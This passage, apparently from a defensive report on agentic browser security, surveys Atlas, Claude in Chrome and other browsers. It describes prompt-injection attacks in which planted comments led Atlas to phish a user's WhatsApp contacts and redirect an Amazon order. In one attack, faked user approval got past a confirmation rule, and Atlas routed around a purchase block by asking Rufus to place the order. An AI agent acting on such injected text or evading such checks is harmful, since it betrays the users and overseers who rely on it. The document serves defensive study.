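In October 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. According to Fortune (2025), it had a "logged out mode", in which the agent worked without the user's account credentials, and a "Watch Mode" meant to keep users attentive on sensitive sites. Logging out is a strong protection because a hijacked agent can't misuse accounts without access to them, but it would also prevent Bob's agent from sending his report.

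OpenAI has discontinued Atlas. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gives August 9, 2026 as its last day and directs users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. The desktop app's built-in browser asks before using a new website, unless the user has already allowed that site or chosen a more permissive setting. Users can also keep lists of allowed and blocked sites. OpenAI tells users to treat website content as untrusted, keep each task specific, and stop the agent if it opens the wrong account or page.

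These approvals apply to a website, so they cover both good and bad actions on it. Once Bob has allowed his email site, the approval covers a message to Dana and one to someone imitating her.

OpenAI offers a stricter option called Lockdown Mode, which limits outbound network requests so that an injected agent has fewer ways to leak data. According to its help page, quoted in Willison (2026), the mode doesn't prevent injections from reaching the model or affecting its answers. It also removes agent mode entirely and limits browsing to cached pages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. The mode is therefore an option only for people who don't need a computer-use agent.

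OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a newer feature that lets websites offer ChatGPT their own tools through a proposed standard called WebMCP, so the agent doesn't have to rely on clicks and typing. This may make some actions easier to check, because a reviewer would see a named operation instead of a pair of coordinates. But the website supplies the tool, so a dishonest site could misdescribe it, as a malicious MCP server can.

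Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, runs two safety classifiers. One checks incoming content for injection attempts, and the other checks every action before it runs. If either flags a risk, the extension blocks the action or pauses for the user's approval. Anthropic warns that the risk is "not zero" and recommends staying on trusted sites for sensitive work. Roesner and Kohlbrenner report that Anthropic also blocks the agent from some sensitive sites, such as banks, so Bob has to pay the supplier's invoice himself if his bank is among them.

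### Seven browsers at the University of Washington

In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested how seven agentic browsers handle the same-origin policy. They built test websites on separate domains, manually gave each agent a set of requests, and recorded what it did. They tested Atlas with and without its agent mode, so the table has eight rows.

| Browser | Reads frames from other origins | Types into a page for the user | Types what a page tells it to | Runs its own scripts in a page |
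|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No | No |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | With permission | With permission | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

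The researchers consider only the four browsers in the top rows exposed to cross-origin attacks. Each can read content from another origin and then act on a page, so a successful injection could make it steal data or submit a form on another site. Data theft attacks succeeded only against Atlas in agent mode. In one version, the outer page stole content from a frame inside it, and in the other, a frame stole content from the page around it. The second is more worrying for ordinary browsing because the malicious frame could be an advertisement, while sensitive sites often refuse to load inside another site's page.

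For the other three, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found the conditions for the attack but no working injection, though they weren't trying to develop sophisticated ones. In their test for the fourth column, they told the agent to do what the page said. That instruction gave the page some authority, so an agent that complied wasn't necessarily making a mistake. The column shows whether an agent will act on a page's text, and a "No" doesn't rule out that a better-disguised injection would work.

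The researchers were concerned that Claude for Chrome can run code inside any page or frame. They used this ability to show how an agent could forge an action on another site, although they asked for the action directly instead of injecting the instruction. Claude and Atlas in agent mode could also read passwords that the page displayed as dots.

Parker's design keeps unrelated frames from the model, so the result for Chrome may seem to contradict it. The first release was simpler, which could explain the result, or the gating function may have classified the frames as relevant.

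The safest browsers were also the least capable. When the user clicks a button to summarise a page, Firefox sends the model the page's text, excluding any frames. An agent like that can't send an email, whether the user asks for it or an attacker does.

Brave, Google and Microsoft responded constructively to the findings. OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection, although the paper calls its attack on Atlas a full proof of concept. Anthropic and Firefox didn't reply. Perplexity hadn't replied when the paper appeared, but a later University of Washington article says it declined the report. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend avoiding agentic browsers for now.

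### A stricter rule from Trail of Bits

The security company Trail of Bits reached a similar diagnosis in January 2026 after assessing several agentic browsers. The company's *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* describes attacks that made agents report false information, log the user into an attacker's account without telling them, and leak personal data from sites where the user was logged in. Restricting the agent to approved domains didn't always prevent a leak, because the researchers could hide data in requests that looked permissible.

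The company doesn't name the products because their vendors declined coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and a vendor agree on when to publish a flaw. Outsiders therefore can't check which flaws the vendors have fixed.

Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a set $O$ of every origin whose content has entered the conversation, and use it to decide where the agent may send requests:

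$$\mathrm{allowed}(O) = \begin{cases} \text{any origin} & \text{if } O = \varnothing \\ \{o\} & \text{if } O = \{o\} \\ \varnothing & \text{if } |O| \geq 2 \end{cases}$$

The last case reflects how hard it is to determine which origin influenced the model's output. The rule doesn't require judging relevance, so there is no gating function to manipulate. But it would block Bob's recipe task, because the agent would have read from two origins by the time it tried to fill the cart. Chrome uses weaker limits to allow such tasks.

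The rule also does not stop all the attacks in Trail of Bits' own assessment. In one, the researchers sent the user a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked an agent to summarise it, the agent leaked the user's contacts or parts of other messages. If the agent had a tool for using the page, it could send the data out through Instagram's own chat. The attack would then involve only one origin, so the rule would allow it.

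*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) provides some evidence that a browser can enforce a policy of this kind with little slowdown. It adds an enforcement mechanism called SOPGuard to BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser. SOPGuard cut the rate of policy violations to zero on the researchers' own benchmark and increased running time by 2.07% to 5.79%. The researchers found no statistically significant loss of usefulness, though there may still be a small one. Stopping violations of an origin policy doesn't necessarily stop prompt injection, as the Instagram attack shows.

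### How Atlas passed its own checks

Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, hijacked Atlas, which it called the most hardened agentic browser it had tested. It presented the results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026.

Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes two attacks. In the first, the user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a thread on X. A planted comment sent the agent to the researchers' website, which presented the attacker's steps as part of the signup. Atlas then opened the user's WhatsApp account and sent a phishing message to every contact. In the second, a similar comment led Atlas to Amazon, where it filled a cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's.

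Atlas had several checks that should have prevented this:

- One classifier looked for malicious pages.
- Another looked for prompt injections.
- A third judged whether the user really meant to act on a sensitive site.
- The system prompt told the agent to ask for confirmation before sending a message.
- A limit in the browser's code stopped the agent from clicking the final purchase button.

The researchers got past every check that relied on a model's judgement. The confirmation rule failed because the agent believed planted text, written as if by the user, which said that approval had already been given. Codex's permission reviewer made the same mistake in He and colleagues' experiment.

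A hard limit stopped Atlas from clicking the purchase button, but Atlas asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did. Zenity concludes that developers need hard limits in code, which is reasonable, but this one blocked only the button when it needed to block the purchase by any route. Restricting which origins Atlas could access would probably have been more effective, since signing up for a newsletter requires neither WhatsApp nor Amazon.

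Multiplying the failure rates of separate checks doesn't reliably give the chance that all of them will fail, because a plausible explanation of why the task requires an action can cause several checks to fail at once.

Zenity reported its findings to OpenAI on January 11, 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged the risk on February 17. Zenity says there is no patch, because reading content and acting on it is the agent's job. But in The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?*, an OpenAI spokesperson says the company deployed an update earlier in the year to address the issue and that the protections extend to the new ChatGPT app. Both could be partly right, since an update can block these particular attacks without removing the underlying weakness. Zenity doesn't describe testing the new app.

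OpenAI had already given Atlas an adversarially trained model and stronger safeguards in December 2025, after its own automated testing found a new class of attacks. It isn't clear whether Zenity ran its tests before or after that update.

Zenity also attacked Claude in Chrome. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, when a user asked the agent to summarise recent emails, an attacker could steal the user's inbox, share files from Google Drive, and take over accounts on Slack and X. Anthropic classified the report as "informative", and SecurityWeek describes the flaws as unpatched.

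All of these attacks are demonstrations by researchers, and none is evidence that criminals have harmed users this way. Zenity spent days revising its attacks and doesn't report how often they worked. A successful demonstration shows that the checks can fail, which matters because anyone can post a comment on a public thread. To estimate the risk to an ordinary user, we would need to know how many malicious comments exist and how often they work on the current product.

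### What the user approves

When the other checks are uncertain, companies leave the decision to the user. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reports that OpenAI advises users to review the agent's actions before confirming them and to avoid broad requests, such as asking it to handle their email however it sees fit.

In Liao and colleagues' tests of Operator, about three quarters fewer attacks succeeded when the user stopped every attack Operator asked about than when the user approved everything. The user couldn't stop the remaining attacks because Operator didn't ask about them.

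Those two users are extremes, and a real person's attention probably declines with repetition. Suppose Bob gets 20 confirmation requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. He would see a harmful one about every 50 days, after approving roughly 1,000 harmless ones. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite usability studies from 2007 to 2010 which found that people don't reliably notice or act on security warnings, and that frequent prompts make them less careful. The studies support the general worry, but they covered older kinds of warnings and didn't measure how often people approve a hijacked agent's action. Trail of Bits expects the same problem if users have to review long documents before the agent reads them.

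Asking less often would reduce fatigue, but Bob can approve the wrong action even when he is paying full attention. Suppose the agent has read the email from the lookalike address and asks, "Send the quarterly sales report to Dana?" The question accurately reflects what the agent believes. Bob does want to send Dana the report, so he says yes, and the agent sends it to the attacker.

A useful confirmation therefore has to show facts that don't come from the agent's account of its own action. In this case, Bob would need to know:

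| Question | What the agent might say | An independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Who will receive it? | "Dana, your accountant" | The full address in the outgoing message, compared with Bob's contact book |
| What is leaving? | "The quarterly report" | The names of the attached files |
| Where did the address come from? | "Her latest email" | The harness's log of the observation in which the address first appeared |
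| Which site will act? | "Your email" | The browser's own record of the page's origin |

The comparison with the contact book matters most, because a warning that the address doesn't match Bob's saved contact would be much harder to miss than one wrong letter. If Bob has no saved contact, the confirmation should show that the address came only from an email.

The harness also has to make sure the approved action is the one that happens. If the recipient changes or the page reloads after Bob approves, his approval should expire, because Xu's experiments show that a screen can easily change before a click. Bob should give his approval through a control that neither the page nor the agent can operate, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest for sensitive actions. A rule in the system prompt isn't enough, since Atlas accepted a planted approval.

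These details are easier to provide in a browser than on a whole desktop. A browser has access to the page's origin and can inspect the request that a form is about to send. A harness that controls the mouse may have only a screenshot and the point where the model is about to click. It could read the button's label from the accessibility tree, but the application supplies that label, which may be false. With such an agent, it may be safer for Bob to carry out the final step himself, provided he checks the recipient on his own screen before he presses Send.
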